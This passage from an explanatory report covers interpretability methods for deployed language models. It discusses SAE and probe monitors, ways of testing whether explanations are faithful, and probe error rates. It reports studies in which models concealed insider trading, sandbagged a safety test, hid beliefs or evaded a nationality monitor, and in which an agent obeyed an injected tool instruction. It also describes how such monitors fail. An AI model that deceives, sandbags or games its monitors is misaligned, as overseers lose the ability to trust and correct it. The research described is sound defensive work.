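### Barclays researchers and open models

Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater, quantitative analysts at Barclays, have published the most detailed work on these methods from inside a bank. They say the views in their first paper are their own, not the bank's. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), they worked with GPT-2 and Google's Gemma, models whose weights anyone can download.

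In one experiment, researchers looked for biased language in loan files. They wrote sentences with obvious bias, noted which SAE features these activated, and then calculated the share of active features that were bias-related. "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan" scored 0.41, and their system flagged it. A sentence about a stable job and a good credit score scored 0.28 and passed. The published results cover only five invented sentences, so they illustrate the idea but do not establish an error rate. The method also detects only biased wording, so it can miss a model that treats women worse on files with no such wording.

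Another experiment used two finance-related features to decide when a model should look something up. If these features made up less than 20% of the total activity, the system searched a database of official filings before answering. The example question was about the filing deadline for Form 8-K, a report that US companies file after major events. With the search, the model gave a more detailed answer and cited a source. But it gave the same four-day limit without the search, so the example does not show that the method prevented an error.

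In the most interesting experiment, Tatsat and Shater asked Gemma 2B to rate financial news on a five-step scale, then repeated the test while increasing the activity of a feature related to credit risk. Correct "very positive" ratings rose from 654 to 953. The number of neutral sentences rated "somewhat positive" fell from 132 to 36, which suggests that the model had not simply become more optimistic. A comparison with an unrelated feature, or with a better prompt, would have strengthened the evidence. Only the provider could run this experiment on a hosted model.

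A year later, Tatsat and Shater (2026) turned to AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a database search or an email program. *Beyond the Black Box: Interpretability of Agentic AI Tool Use* describes a monitor they built for two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. Just before each step, the monitor averages the model's activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers and converts them into SAE features. One probe then estimates whether the step needs a tool, and another estimates whether the next tool call carries low, medium or high risk.

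They also compared these SAE probes with probes on the raw activations, a later test in the dispute about SAEs. The new benchmark below is a second set of tasks that they did not train the probes on.

| Judgement | Model | Probe on activations | Probe on SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, familiar data | GPT-OSS 20B | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Tool needed, familiar data | Gemma 3 27B | 81.0% | 71.4% |
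| Tool needed, new benchmark | GPT-OSS 20B | 84.7% | 87.6% |
| Tool needed, new benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | 81.9% | 77.7% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | GPT-OSS 20B | 52.2% | 46.6% |
| Risk level, new benchmark | Gemma 3 27B | 52.9% | 43.7% |

The simpler probe did better in five of the six comparisons. Tatsat and Shater kept the SAE anyway, because an auditor can see which features contributed to a warning. How much that helps depends on the features' labels. For Gemma, the main features behind the risk score are about passwords and logging in, which makes sense. For GPT-OSS, they include "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data", which would not help an auditor much. Tatsat and Shater add that the features may change with the model version and how the SAE was trained.

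The headline accuracy for risk can also mislead. On familiar data, the SAE probe for GPT-OSS classified the risk level correctly in 90.3% of 987 tool calls. But 876 of those calls were low-risk, so a monitor that labelled every call low-risk would have been right 88.8% of the time. The SAE probe caught 49 of the 69 high-risk calls, or 71%. In a slightly different sample, the probe on raw activations caught 64 of 83 high-risk calls, or 77%, and raised fewer false alarms.

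Tatsat and Shater used keywords to sort tools by risk level, so sending an email counts as high-risk and searching as low-risk. A deployer can apply the same rule without access to activations. A hosted model normally only proposes a tool call, and the deployer's software carries it out, so that software can hold every proposed email for approval.

The monitor is more useful when an agent fails to call a tool it needs, because there is then no proposed call to inspect. GPT-OSS missed 34.2% of the necessary calls in one test, and the probe flagged about three-quarters of those misses. It also wrongly flagged 225 of 966 steps that required no tool. That rate of false alarms would be tolerable if a warning only made the agent check again, but not if every warning went to an employee.

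The researchers also switched off the most important features to see whether the monitor's verdict changed. They say this tests the monitor, not the agent's own decision. To test that decision, they would have to change activations while the agent writes its answer. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) describes the monitor as a research setup, so other banks should not cite it as a control that Barclays relies on every day.

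### What a sidecar cannot explain

In Barclays' experiments, the monitor read the model that was making the decision, while at Rakuten it read a different one. Using a separate model was enough for Rakuten because whether a message contains an address depends only on the message, not on which model replies to it. Anyone can check the sidecar's answer by reading the message.

A sidecar, like Ember's readings of Llama, cannot show why the hosted model answered as it did, even when both models give an email the same label. The sidecar might have responded to "charged twice" while the hosted model responded to the customer's angry tone.

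Research on agents shows why it matters which model's activations a deployer reads. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe on an agent's own activations could detect when the agent needed a tool, even when it then failed to use one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that a model's activations also predict whether it will call a tool, and that changing them can reverse the decision. A sidecar's activations might show that it needs a calculator for a sum the larger hosted model can do unaided. Even if a sidecar reads all of the hosted model's output, it gives no evidence about reasoning the hosted model doesn't write down.

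The two methods are more useful together. Suppose the insurer worries that its hosted model treats emails differently when they mention an illness. A sidecar probe can find the emails that contain health data and mark the relevant words. The insurer replaces those words with something neutral, sends both versions to the hosted model and compares the labels. If the model labels 70% of the original emails "complaint" but only 40% of the altered ones, the health data affects its answers. The insurer uses the probe only to select what to test, so the probe's mistakes could cause some emails to be missed but would not invalidate the difference measured on the others.

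### When to run an open-weight model instead

If a business needs evidence about what happens inside the model that makes its decisions, and the provider won't supply it, the business should consider using an open-weight model instead. It could then run its probes on the same model that answers its customers.

Running the analysis oneself makes most sense when the claim is about the model's internal use of some information. For example, the lender may want to know whether its model infers ethnicity from an address and uses it. With a hosted model, the lender can only swap addresses and compare the answers, but a new address also changes other things, such as local house prices. With an open model, it can fit a probe for ethnicity, remove that direction from the activations while leaving the file unchanged, and see whether the suggestions change. The result still needs checking, since removing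 one direction may disturb others.

Open weights also suit a business that has to defend a decision years later, because it can keep an exact copy of the model and rerun the file. An outside reviewer can do the same, which few hosted services allow. A business that isn't allowed to send customers' text to another company has another reason to use open weights.

The drawbacks of running an open model depend mostly on the task. At two bytes per weight, Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and Gemma 3 27B about 54, so either fits on a single large processor. The business must also secure the system, keep it running and employ someone who can build and test probes. The larger drawback may be lost accuracy. Suppose that, on 1,000 labelled emails, the insurer's hosted model gets 965 right and the open model 950. With 20,000 emails a month, the open model would make about 300 more mistakes each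 month. Fine-tuning it on the insurer's own emails might close the gap. For a task as simple as sorting emails into three groups, a small classifier like DeBERTa might do just as well, and the insurer would not have to explain a large model.

Summarising long loan files is harder, and using a weaker model for it could do more harm than the extra evidence prevents. The lender can support its claims about bias and about the cause of a single phrase with outputs alone, so switching to an open model would help little with those. It could keep the hosted model for summaries and use an open one for the "approve" or "decline" suggestion, where the lender is most likely to have to explain what the model relied on.

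## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Suppose the lender runs an open model that suggests "approve" or "decline" for each loan file. On one file, the lender's engineer reports that the model suggested "decline" because of a feature labelled "missed payments". The underwriter finds this convincing because the file records two missed payments, but it would look just as convincing if the model had relied on the applicant's postcode. The lender needs tests that an unfaithful explanation would probably fail.

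A reviewer would run the five tests below in order, because the early ones can rule out a whole method before anyone spends time on a particular explanation. The lender can run all five on its open model. For a hosted model, it would need the provider, or a reviewer with access to the model's internals, to run most of them.

### Randomising the model

The reviewer replaces some or all of the model's weights with random numbers and runs the explanation method again. This removes what the model learned about loans, so the explanation should change. If the method still reports "missed payments", the finding came from the text of the file or from the method itself.

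Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced this test in 2018 for methods that highlight the important parts of an image. Some methods still fail it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that SplitLRP ranked the parts of the image in almost exactly the same order as before (a rank correlation of about 1.00).

The test can also mislead if the reviewer chooses a poor measure of similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares an image model's explanations before and after its weights were randomised. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) warns that similarity scores can stay high because some structure from the input survives the randomisation.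 A reviewer should therefore compare the top-ranked items, which are the ones people read.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the test to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They took open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and made copies with random weights. They trained SAEs on the original models and the copies, then had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. To score each label, they marked certain words in texts and asked the language model whether those words activated the feature.

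On the largest model, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained model. Scores stayed near chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise instead of words, so high scores were not automatic. But a high score does not show that a feature reflects anything the model learned.

A random network still receives different numbers for different words, so some of its features can respond reliably to "refund". Heap and colleagues found that features from the random copies mostly responded to one or a few tokens, even in late layers, while those from the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They measured this range using entropy. A feature active only on "refund" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one whose activity is spread evenly over "refund", "repay", "reimburse" and "return" has log₂(4) = 2 bits. If the lender's "missed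 payments" feature is active only on the word "missed", the lender learns little more from it than from a keyword search.

Heap and colleagues add that even a random network computes something, which an SAE might describe faithfully. Their result counts more against the label score than against SAEs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that attribution, probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can all give plausible explanations of untrained networks. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends that researchers test every finding against explicit alternatives.

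### Comparing with a random explanation

A reviewer can also randomise the explanation and leave the model unchanged. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of an SAE at or near random values, trained the rest, and compared the result with normal SAEs on open models such as Gemma 2 2B.

The partly random SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones. Using the features' labels, a language model predicted with 87% accuracy which texts would activate them, against 90% for normal SAEs. A single feature could identify a concept, such as a text's topic, with 69% accuracy, against 72%. The researchers also tried to edit single facts in the model, for example making it place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 on this test, and the normal ones scored 0.72.

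The closest matches mostly came from a version that was not very random. In that version, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point r. Training could therefore reach any direction of the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is at right angles to r and training chooses it freely. A feature could still have a similarity of about 0.6 with a real concept. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6, and a measure of reconstruction fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

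Completely random directions scored 70% at identifying concepts with a single feature, the same as the normal sparse autoencoder (SAE). The SAE had 73,728 features, so some would fit almost any concept by chance. A provider that says "feature 5,213 detects health data" should therefore compare that feature with the best one from an equally large random set.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves, so they knew which features the SAEs should find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth found 43%. The features they found were mostly the common ones. This is a problem for anyone searching for a hidden objective, which might be active only rarely. The researchers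 call their results a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

The equivalent test for a probe is to shuffle the labels. An activation from Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 emails perfectly, even if their labels came from coin tosses. On new emails, that probe would be right about half the time. High accuracy on the training emails is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property.

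### Comparing methods

If two methods explain the same output differently, at least one of them may be wrong. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The same study compared six attribution methods, and according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5.

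But two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Single deletions and Shapley values gave different scores on the loan file that recorded the same missed payments twice, and both were correct because they measured different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore advises reviewers to check first that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same pieces and remove information in the same way. The paper also cites a proof that no attribution method can have all of a short list of desirable properties, so some disagreement is unavoidable.

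Once the reviewer has ruled out such differences, a method whose explanations don't match the rest deserves suspicion. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested six methods on two language-model classifiers. The method whose explanations differed most from the others was also the most biased, meaning it favoured certain words or positions regardless of the text.

A model's explanations of its own decision can also be inconsistent with each other. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026), researchers asked models to decide whether two records described the same thing, then to say which details mattered and which changes would reverse the decision. The details in the two answers overlapped little for ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1. They overlapped more for Claude 4.6, but according to the paper, this does not necessarily make the explanations more effective.

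Peer review does not settle such conflicts reliably. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used experiments that could not be compared. A lender that had read only one of the first two papers would have had no reason to doubt it.

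### Changing the named component

The most direct test is to change the component named in the explanation and see whether the output changes as predicted. The reviewer should write down the prediction first. For example, the reviewer might predict that suppressing the "missed payments" feature will lower the probability of "decline" from 0.80 to below 0.50, while suppressing an unrelated feature of the same strength will hardly change it.

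Some explanations pass such tests. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) studied 60 mistakes by language models and altered the input tokens that attribution methods ranked highest. With two of the methods, changing about two tokens on average corrected all 60 mistakes. With a plain gradient method, some mistakes remained.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, had much less success with an agent that browses websites. The agent, built on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of available actions on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. The researchers identified the attention and MLP components that seemed responsible and strengthened or weakened them. Their best attempt corrected only 8.9% of the invalid actions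 and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

A direction taken from a probe worked better. Pushing the activations along it corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. In 1,000 actions, that would correct about 277 and spoil about 47. But the direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. It was useful for controlling the agent with one prompt format, but it didn't explain why the agent invents actions.

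Their experiments also show two ways to misread an intervention:

- A large change can simply break the model. When the researchers amplified one MLP tenfold, the agent produced a meaningless string instead of a plausible invented action. If the lender's model stops saying "decline" because it now writes nonsense, this does not confirm the explanation.
- A component can matter even if removing it changes nothing. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value earlier, so it could recover that value from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

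For circuits, researchers usually turn the test into a ratio. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, use the example of choosing a verb after "The book on the table" or "The books on the table". They measure how much the model's preference for singular verbs changes between the two phrases, first with the full model and then with only the circuit free to respond:

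faithfulness = change with the circuit / change with the full model

If the full model's preference rises by 0.8 and the circuit's by 0.7, the faithfulness is 0.875, close to the ideal of 1. The ratio is misleading when the full model's preference hardly changes. If it rises by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the gap between them is only 0.20. Wu and colleagues found such extreme scores and concluded that most were harmless and came from dividing by a very small number. A reviewer should ask for the gap as well as the ratio.

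### Rewording the input

An explanation should normally stay the same when the input is reworded without changing its meaning. If the lender changes "the applicant missed two payments" to "two payments were missed by the applicant", and the model still suggests "decline", the lender would expect the same features to be active.

Researchers often measure this with the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number that appear in either:

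J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists.

Wu and colleagues found that a circuit from one prompt can fail to explain how the model handles another prompt for the same task. They gave GPT-2 small 1,000 prompts for the verb task, written in several sentence patterns, and found the circuit for each prompt. The patterns fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. In one case, the researchers altered a circuit to encourage plural verbs, and the same change encouraged singular verbs on another prompt. They conclude that it may be impossible to find one circuit that covers everything people would call a single task.

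Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that circuits were more stable under rewording, with an average Jaccard index of 0.799. They averaged over whole sets of prompts before extracting each circuit, which could hide differences between individual prompts. When they redrew the same number of prompts at random from the original set, the index fell to 0.561. They tentatively suggest requiring an index of at least 0.8 over at least 100 such redraws before calling a circuit stable, which is higher than their own circuits averaged.

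### Ladner and Althoff's worst cases

Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested feature readings much more harshly in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. They studied SAEs for five small open models and, for four of them, also transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reproduce an MLP's output. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and reworded the text before it in three ways. A minor change replaced one word with a synonym, a medium change replaced all the content words, and a major change had a language model rewrite the sentence.

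They then looked for the worst case:

1. They ran every rewording through the model and recorded the activation at the chosen word.
2. They noted the lowest and highest value of each number in the activation, which defines a box containing all the rewordings.
3. They searched the box for the point that changed the 20 most active features the most.

When two lists of 20 features have s in common, their Jaccard index is J = s / (40 − s), so an index of 0.37 means they share about 11 features. The table gives the average over all layers for the SAEs.

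| Model | Minor change: index | Features shared | Major change: index | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 11 of 20 | 0.13 | 5 of 20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 13 of 20 | 0.20 | 7 of 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 16 of 20 | 0.42 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 16 of 20 | 0.44 | 12 of 20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 18 of 20 | 0.54 | 14 of 20 |

The paper highlights drops of 73% for minor changes and 95% for major ones. Both figures come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, which was the least stable of the nine networks tested. Transcoders were far more stable than SAEs on GPT-2, averaging 0.79 after minor changes, but less stable on Gemma 2 2B, at 0.57.

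These figures also describe points in the box, which may not match any real sentence. If two rewordings have the activations (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1), the box also contains (0.6, 0.9), which neither produces. Ordinary rewordings may therefore change the features less than the table suggests. However, the search may have missed worse points in the box.

Ladner and Althoff illustrate the danger with a request about how someone could culture a sample using laboratory equipment. For this request, four of the eight most active features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology or related subjects. The search found a point where all four dropped out of the top eight, while three unrelated features, including one about copyright, remained. A safety reviewer who relied on these features might have let the request through. The box covered harmless changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", but the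 example does not show that this replacement alone would push the four features out of the top eight.

### Certified bounds and retraining

A search can show only that an explanation fails somewhere. To guarantee that it holds everywhere in the box, Ladner and Althoff used formal verification, which calculates limits that no point in the box can exceed.

An SAE computes each feature's value as w·h + b, then sets most of the values to zero. If each number in h can change by at most ε, the value w·h + b can change by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With w = (1.5, −2.0), h = (2.0, 0.5), b = 0 and ε = 0.1, the value is 2.0 and can change by at most 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35, so it stays between 1.65 and 2.35. The feature will remain in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach 1.65.

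Ladner and Althoff also certified how closely each SAE reproduces the model's activations across the box. This check is necessary because an SAE that always showed the same harmless features would have a perfect Jaccard index but be useless to a reviewer. They found substantial errors at every layer of GPT-2, with larger errors in later layers.

They then retrained the SAE for a middle layer of GPT-2, penalising its possible errors across the whole box. This lowered the certified limit on the error by about 90%. It also reduced the number of active features from about 74 to 14, which would make the readings easier to review, but made the SAE slightly less accurate on the original sentences. However, for a very small box, where each number could move by only 0.01, the retrained SAE's certified limit was nearly three times as high as the original's.

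Retraining hardly improved the overlap between features. Only two or three of the top 20 features were certain to remain, which guarantees a Jaccard index of just 0.05 to 0.08. Ladner and Althoff think the model may be the cause. Its next-word prediction changed on 21% of the minor rewordings, and a faithful explanation should change when the model's computation does.

A reviewer can partly separate these causes by recording the output as well as the features. Suppose the lender rewords 200 files and the model keeps its suggestion on 180 of them. If the "missed payments" feature stays in the top 20 on 171 of those, the explanation held for 95% of the rewordings that did not change the suggestion. The lender should also look at the 20 files where the suggestion changed, because they show how stable the model is.

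The certificates are still far from covering a commercial model. The largest model in the study has 2.6 billion weights, and the method checks each layer separately. Ladner and Althoff could not yet combine these checks into a guarantee for a whole model.

### Who chooses the explanation

These tests are less useful if the provider runs many analyses and shows the deployer only one. Méloux and colleagues show how much choice a provider might have. They tried seven combinations of standard settings to find the circuit that Llama 3.2 1B Instruct uses to follow a given year with a later one. Two of the resulting circuits had 10 and 28 connections and shared only 3. The difference in size explains only part of this, since 7 of the smaller circuit's 10 connections were missing from the larger one. Both circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs, so a reviewer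 could not tell from the error rate alone which to believe.

Suppose a provider wants to show the lender that its model relies on missed payments and not on postcodes. If it runs seven independent analyses, and each has a 20% chance of producing that result by chance, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁷, or 79%. The provider could then report a misleading result without lying, because its engineers may sincerely think that the analysis with the reassuring result is the one that worked.

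The provider has commercial reasons to prefer that result, since a finding about postcodes could lose it a customer or expose it to a claim. The lender may prefer it too, because it would rather not discover discrimination in its own decisions. They should therefore agree on the method, settings and files before anyone runs the analysis, and the provider should report every run. An even better safeguard is for someone with no stake in the answer to draw the files at random.

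### Calls for common review standards

Interpretability has no widely enforced standard for this kind of review. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms of published work, and develop guidelines from them. They also want a record of the experiments and assumptions behind each claim, so that a reviewer can see which other claims are undermined if one of them is wrong.

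Lan and colleagues propose initial guidelines that match several of the tests above. They recommend that researchers run a method on random models or scrambled labels, confirm correlations with interventions, and report results on random samples, including the failures. They compare the guidelines with GRADE, a shared framework for judging the quality of evidence in medicine. They warn against treating the guidelines as a checklist that proves a study correct, and say that nobody should rely on an audit system until people have tested it in practice. Barez and colleagues also propose a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's internals.

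In the meantime, a deployer could use its contract to require the provider to report the results of all five tests, with the numbers and settings, for any explanation the deployer will repeat to a customer or supervisor.

### When a partly faithful explanation is enough

Many researchers would say these tests are too demanding. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends judging methods by measured results on practical tasks, rather than trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Interpretability has produced practical results before. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives the example of two researchers who used a new attribution method in 2013 to find a leading image classifier.

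This is a good argument when someone can measure the tool's errors, as the lender can with its probe for unsupported figures. A misleading feature label would do little harm there because nobody relies on it.

The argument fails when the explanation itself is the evidence. Suppose the lender sends 1,000 refusal notices, and its explanations name the true main reason 95% of the time. About 50 applicants would receive a false reason, and the lender would not know which ones. US law requires accurate reasons in each notice, so a high average would not excuse the false ones. The 95% figure would also be hard to establish, because someone would already have to know the true reasons. If the claim is instead that a model has no hidden objective, there may never be an outcome to check it against.

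Even researchers who favour the practical approach do not promise this kind of evidence. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI models are thinking. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticises the approach, arguing that researchers who focus on measured results will end up neglecting understanding. Its example is the NLA, which can invent details and does not show which part of an activation led to its description.

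A lender can still use a partly faithful explanation to decide what to test. If a feature suggests that the model relies on missed payments, the lender can delete them from the input and check whether the output changes. The result does not depend on the feature or its label.

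## Measuring a probe's errors on the deployer's own traffic

A business can rely on a probe without knowing how the model works, because each score is a prediction that someone can check. For example, if the provider's probe detects unsupported figures in loan summaries, the lender's staff can compare the summaries with the original files and count the probe's errors. Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends judging methods by measured results, and reports that it learned far more about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from tasks with a measurable outcome than from measuring how well they reconstruct activations.

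### From scores to error rates

A probe gives each case a score, and the deployer flags every case at or above a chosen threshold. Moving the threshold changes both recall (the share of true cases flagged) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless cases flagged).

For example, a probe might score five summaries. The two with unsupported figures score 0.9 and 0.4, and the three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe catches one faulty summary and flags one sound one. At 0.35, it catches both faulty summaries and still flags only one sound one.

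Researchers often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. The five summaries form six pairs of one faulty and one harmless summary, and the faulty one scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

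A probe can have a high AUROC and still be useless at the false alarm rate a deployer can accept. Suppose 94 of 100 sound summaries score below 0.3, the other six score 0.9, and every faulty summary scores 0.7. The AUROC is 0.94, but a lender that can accept false alarms on at most 5% of sound summaries has to set the threshold above 0.9, and the probe then catches none of the faulty ones.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. The probe ranked the agent's runs with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance to keep false alarms within 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The test was small, but it shows why a deployer should ask for recall at a stated false-positive rate.

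### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an insurer wants to use a probe to find emails that threaten its staff. Of a million emails, 0.1% contain a threat. The probe has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

- True cases: 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000
- Caught: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Missed: 1,000 − 950 = 50
- Harmless emails flagged: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of flags that are right: 950 / (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

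The insurer's staff would have to read 10,940 emails, which at three minutes each takes about 550 hours. That may still be worthwhile, because they would read about 12 emails to find each threat, instead of about 1,000 without the probe. But the insurer could not block every flagged email automatically, because that would block more than ten harmless emails for each threat.

The result depends heavily on how common the true cases are. The table keeps the same probe and the same million emails.

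| Share of true cases | Caught | Harmless emails flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

A provider that advertises "91% of flags correct" may have tested its probe on data in which 10% of cases were true ones. A much smaller share of the probe's flags would be correct for an insurer whose true cases are a hundred times rarer.

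The 95% is itself an estimate. If it comes from a test in which the probe caught 190 of 200 threats, the true recall could easily be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.95 and n = 200 it runs from about 91% to 97%, so the probe might miss anywhere from 27 to 90 of the 1,000 threats.

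Uncertainty about the false-positive rate can matter more. If the probe flagged 2 of 200 harmless test emails, the interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%, or 2,700 to 35,700 false alarms per million emails. The insurer would not know whether it needed one reviewer or several. Testing the probe on thousands of harmless emails, which are easy to collect, would settle this.

### Probes for deceptive answers

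A probe can have low published error rates that may not hold on other data, as research on deception shows. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) is the source of the figure that Seth and Sankarapu cite, 95–99% of deceptive responses caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained these probes. They inserted simple factual statements, such as one about the size of blue whales, as the model's reply. Each statement appeared twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They recorded the activations at each token except the last five, so that the probe could not learn from whether the finished statement was true, and trained a linear classifier to tell which instruction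 the model had received.

The probe then detected deception in much richer scenarios, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety test, with an AUROC of 0.96 or higher. That is impressive for a classifier trained on plain facts, but the probe also sometimes fired on honest responses and had picked up accidental patterns from its training data.

The recall figure has not held up as well. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the released code that sets the threshold. Correcting it reduced recall at a 1% false-positive rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. The problem could not have shown up in the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. The 1% also refers to a particular set of control responses, as *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim,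 2026) notes, so other honest answers might trigger the probe more often.

Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe by the same recipe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten deception data sets. The average AUROC was 0.689, and on one data set it was 0.374, worse than guessing. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson under instructions to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer as deceptive. But when the researchers trained a separate probe on part of each data set and tested it on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations contained the information, and a probe trained on matching examples could find it. This is a strong argument for training and testing probes on data from the deployment.

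A probe can score well on matching data by relying on a shortcut. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected false answers from models playing characters such as a flat-earther, and true answers from the same models under an ordinary prompt. One of the Goldowsky-Dill probes separated them with an AUROC of 0.862. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438, so the probe had probably been responding largely to the prompt. In another test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The probe's AUROC was 0.170, which suggests that it was detecting whether the answer followed the instruction rather than whether it was honest.

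The lender's data could contain a similar shortcut. If most of the faulty summaries in a test set came from long files, a probe that detected only length would look accurate. The lender can check for this by comparing the probe's scores on faulty and sound summaries of files of similar length.

For deception, even the correct labels are uncertain. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception. They describe a model that summarises loan applications and was trained with a reward for favouring certain nationalities and a penalty from a monitor for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. An evaluator can't mark a deception probe right or wrong on this case without knowing whether the model was planning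 to fool the monitor or had only acquired a reflex.

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, that the models discussed openly in their written reasoning. They scored detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers the detector passes. Guessing scores 0.5. Two earlier detectors, including a probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type, scored 0.50 and 0.52. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the belief. They conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

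Deployers mostly need properties that are easier to judge. For example, two employees with the loan file in front of them will usually agree on whether it supports a figure in the summary.

### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Google has tested probes under conditions much closer to daily use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained mostly on short prompts, because long ones made training far more expensive, then tested the probes on attacks hidden among large amounts of code. Their findings informed the probes Google runs in Gemini.

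| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (20 scoring heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

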